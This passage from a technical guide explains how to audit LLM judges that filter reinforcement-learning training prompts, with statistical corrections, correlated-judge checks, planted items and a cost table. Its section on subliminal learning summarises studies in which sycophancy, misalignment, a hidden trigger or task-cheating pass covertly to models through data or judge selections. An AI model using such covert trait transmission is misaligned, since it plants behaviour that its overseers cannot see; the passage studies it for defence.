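*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of the heat that cities release, describes an audit of this type. A language model screened the literature and rejected 2,497 papers with medium or high confidence. A second run of the same screening flagged 154 of them, and 25 of those belonged in the review. People then checked a random sample of the remaining rejections, weighted toward the medium-confidence ones, and found another 12 that belonged. The model had rejected those 12 papers twice, so repeating the screening was not enough to catch all its mistakes.

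### Combining many judge scores with few human labels

Human labels cost much more than judge scores, so statisticians have developed methods that use both. Three of these methods apply directly to a filtered pool.

The worked audit weights each item by the inverse of its chance of being selected. This requires no assumption about the judge, whose verdict is used only to divide the pool into groups. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies such weights when an algorithm decides which comparisons people label, and combines them with a judge's predictions.

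The *Rogan–Gladen correction* starts from the judge's error rates. If the judge accepts a share $\hat{a}$ of a pool, the estimated share of good prompts is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{a} - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

This is the same adjustment used for noisy rewards, applied to an average instead of a single verdict. In the worked audit, the judge accepts 1,000 of 73,000 bad prompts ($\rho^+$ = 1.4%) and rejects 8,000 of 27,000 good ones ($\rho^-$ = 29.6%). If the same judge later keeps 25% of a new pool, the formula gives an estimate that 34% of that pool is good.

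*Prediction-powered inference* takes the judge's average over the whole pool and subtracts its average error on a labelled random sample. If $a_j$ is the judge's verdict on sampled prompt $j$, $h_j$ is the human label and $m$ is the size of the sample, then

$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{a} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(a_j - h_j)$$

Suppose people label 500 random prompts from the full pool. They approve 130, while the judge accepted 95, five of them wrongly. The judge's acceptance rate on this sample is therefore 7 percentage points too low. Adding 7 points to its 20% acceptance rate on the full pool gives an estimate of 27%. The margin of error is 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for the human labels alone. Reaching the same precision without the judge would take about 1,130 human labels.

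A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor between 0 and 1, which the data determine. If the judge is useless, the factor is near 0 and the result is close to the plain average of the human labels. The method still needs a reasonable number of labels, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes a software package for such tests, sets a minimum of 15.

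Recent papers disagree about which correction suits language-model judges. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays unbiased when the labelled set has a different share of right answers from the set of interest. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half of the answers of interest are right but only a quarter of the labelled answers are, prediction-powered inference gives an estimate of 40% instead of the true 50%.

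The disagreement over whether to use prediction-powered inference or Rogan–Gladen is mostly about where the labels come from. An auditor who has kept the rejects can label a random sample of the whole pool, which makes prediction-powered inference the better choice. Rogan–Gladen is useful for a pool without fresh labels, but only if the judge's error rates are the same there as where they were measured.

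The Rogan–Gladen formula is also unreliable when its error rates are estimated from few labels. The study of recommenders had only three labels of one type for a film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses 164 labelled pairs to correct a classifier that marks pairs of review comments as similar, and sets any negative result to zero.

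A weak judge may add nothing. Lee and colleagues compared two ways to use the same number of human labels. One was to measure a judge's error rates and correct its estimate, and the other was to estimate the result directly from the labels. On a public collection of chatbot comparisons, the direct estimate was more precise than the corrected one for all seven judges they tested. On a second benchmark, a judge's corrected estimate was more precise than the direct one.

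### Error rates from kept prompts may not apply to the rejects

The judge's error rates on the training set can give badly wrong estimates when used to correct its results on other prompts. In the earlier example of problems without a solution, the judge made no mistakes on the prompts that stayed in the training set, so both measured error rates are zero. With those rates, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the policy's accuracy on the 100 removed problems is 0%, but its actual accuracy is 60%.

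Selection makes this failure likely, because the filter sorts prompts by the same verdicts whose errors the auditor wants to measure. But error rates can differ between sets even without a filter. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge biology answers from two models. Youden's index was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better model appear worse, with an interval that excluded the true value.

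The error rates for the rejects have to come from labelled rejects. A developer who changes the policy, the judge or the source of prompts should measure these rates again.

### Using other judges to search the rejects

Paying people to read hundreds of rejects is slow, so developers may prefer to ask a second judge. The overlap between two judges can even seem to show how many mistakes both have missed. Ecologists use this idea to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, then see how many of a second catch already carry marks. If two judges find $n_1$ and $n_2$ wrongly removed prompts, and $m$ of those are the same, the estimated total is

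$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 wrongful removals and each judge finds 800 of them. If their misses are independent, both judges find 640 of the same removals. The formula then gives 800 × 800 / 640 = 1,000. The judges found 960 between them, so the estimate correctly implies that neither found the other 40.

The estimate is too low if the judges miss the same prompts. Hossain and colleagues found that three leading models from different companies were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. If the two judges' misses had the same correlation as those models' errors, 0.56, both judges would find the same 730 wrongful removals. They would find 870 between them, and the formula would give a total of 877. The auditor would conclude that about seven wrongful removals remain unfound, when the actual number is 130.

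Adding more judges does not solve this. Gupta and Joshi repeat Kohli's finding that nine frontier judges are worth about two independent ones. In Kohli's test on pairs of sentences, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. At that level, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than 2.6 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. However, Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, and people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

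*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for labeling product data, estimating that its 21 judge configurations amount to 2.6 effective votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family contributes more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel. Hossain and colleagues increased the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five small open models to six leading ones, but the mixed panel was still slightly less accurate (91.5%) than three of the leading models on their own (93.3%).

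A second judge can also mark correct decisions as wrong. In a study of clinical notes, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a model audited 40 decisions by a panel of judges and marked three as wrong. A clinician reviewed those three and agreed with the panel each time. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they are a good reason to have a person check the mistakes a model reports.

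The safest way to use other judges is to choose which examples people check. An auditor can have people check a large share of the rejects that a second judge would have kept and a small random share of those that both judges reject, then weight each result by the inverse of its chance of being checked. Mistakes that both judges make can appear only in the second group, so the auditor should always sample some of it.

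### Planting items with known answers

An auditor can create items whose correct verdict is already known, mix them into the pool and check which ones the filter removes, instead of searching for the judge's mistakes. If the auditor plants 60 sound problems without a solution and the filter removes 54, the auditor learns before training starts that the judge wrongly rejects most problems of this kind. The auditor can reuse the same items whenever the judge's version or instructions change.

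*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tests language-model judges under different conditions by inserting a known error of a known type, such as a critical omission, into one answer and checking whether each judge detects it. Convincing errors were hard to make. Of 2,092 items, 431 still failed a subtlety test after up to three more attempts, and more than half of those were omissions. Excluding the 431 items changed no judge's result by more than 2.4 percentage points, so the conclusions do not depend on them.

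Planted items cover only the kinds of mistake someone thought of. They may also be cleaner than real prompts, or easier to recognise, so the judge's accuracy on them is not an estimate of its accuracy on the pool. They are most useful for confirming a suspected blind spot, while random checks are better for finding one that nobody suspects.

### Checks before and after training

Before training, the auditor can collect answers known to be correct, sort them by category and count how many the judge rejects in each. Yue and Vance report that when a judge rejected at most two of the twelve correct answers about former-state capitals, the policy lost no more than 12% of that category. When it rejected seven or more, the loss was between 28% and 98%. These thresholds may not hold for other tasks, but it is a clear warning if the judge rejects more than half of a category's correct answers.

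The auditor should also set aside a random part of the pool before the judge sees it, and label it using people or a trusted answer key. The judge can score a copy of this set for comparison, but its verdicts must not affect which prompts the set contains or how the final test is graded. A held-out set drawn after filtering has the same gaps as the training data, so a policy that can no longer handle a whole category of prompts can still score well on it.

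After training, the results need to be broken down by category, because an average can hide the loss of a small one. A random set of 1,000 prompts would contain only two or three from a category that makes up 0.25% of the total, so small categories need extra prompts. With 60 prompts in each, a 20-point drop is usually visible, but a five-point drop is not.

A widening gap between training reward and trusted accuracy is another warning sign, but it cannot show that the filter removed prompts if those prompts are missing from both measurements.

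### What an audit of the content can miss

All these checks rely on a person being able to tell whether a prompt or an answer is good by reading it. Research on *subliminal learning* shows that data can change a model's behaviour even when nothing in the text looks wrong.

Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing everything except the numbers, they trained a "student" on the lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the teacher's favourite more often than it had before training.

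In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) and disappeared when they trained the full model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one case, the student named the wolf in 9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% of answers when the instructions matched those used in training and in 13% when there were none.

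A judge that only filters training data can pass on a trait through its choices, as can a teacher that writes the data. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an unbiased student write lists of numbers. The judge, a second copy of the same model, picked the best and worst list for each prompt by how much more likely each became when the judge was told to love a particular animal. Training the student on these preferences moved it towards that animal, and training it on the reversed preferences moved it away. The effect was weakest for one of the three animals they tried.

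In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found the same with GRPO, where the student receives only a score for each of its own answers. They ran 48 versions of the experiment and found transfer in 17 at a 5% false-discovery rate. The shifts were small, and in several versions the student's actual choice of animal did not change. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. The reward was also unusual because it measured how likely the judge was to write the text itself. Even so, when the judges favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these tendencies appeared in the student's answers.

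The closest parallel to a filter is an experiment in which a model only selects from data that others wrote. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a small model to choose 25,000 preference pairs from 740,000, favouring those that fitted a hidden instruction to be sycophantic or misaligned. Earlier work had found that pairs chosen this way look unrelated to the instruction. Models trained on them still showed more of the trait than models trained on randomly selected pairs, and the effect can pass between different models. The selection was deliberate, and it is unknown how often an ordinary quality filter has a similar effect by accident.

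Removing suspicious items does not seem to be a reliable defence. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models acquired a preference from paraphrases of ordinary text, even when the paraphrases had passed strict checks for faithfulness. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that tracing a trait to individual training examples does not reliably filter it out. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

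By the same logic, auditing a filtered training set means testing the judge, then comparing the trained policy with one trained on a random selection of the same size. The comparison has to cover traits beyond the one an auditor suspects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference can shift the student towards related preferences, sometimes more strongly than towards the teacher's own. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a hidden trigger and a tendency to cheat on tasks, though it too found the effect sensitive to the set-up.

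### The steps in order and what they cost

The costs below assume the worked example's 100,000 prompts, 20 categories and five minutes per human label. Difficult mathematics or medical questions would take much longer. If the budget covers only one round of human checks, it should go to the 400 random rejects, because they give an estimate of the total damage without assumptions about the judge.

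| Step | What to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set aside 1,000 random prompts before filtering, add extra ones from small categories, and label them all | At least 83 hours of labelling, or little if a trusted answer key exists |
| 2 | Test the judge on 20 known-right answers and some planted items from each category | 400 answers plus the planted items, and a few hours to a few days of preparation |
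| 3 | Run the filter, keep all four records and let a random 1% of rejects through | Usually under a few gigabytes of storage, and 800 extra training prompts, or 4% |
| 4 | Check 400 random rejects and 400 kept prompts without showing the judge's verdicts, then recheck the mistakes found | About 72 hours |
| 5 | Check 60 rejects from each category | 1,200 labels, or 100 hours, less any that step 4 already covered |
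| 6 | Run a judge from another model family over the rejects and have people check more of those it would keep | 80,000 judge calls, plus about 8 hours for every 100 extra checks |
| 7 | Repair or replace the filter where it fails, then repeat steps 4 and 5 on the affected categories | 5 hours for each category checked again |
| 8 | After training, test the policy on the set from step 1 and report results by category | One evaluation run, plus grading time if there is no answer key |
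| 9 | Train a comparison policy on 20,000 random prompts and test both for unexpected changes in behaviour | About as much as the original training run, or less with a smaller model |
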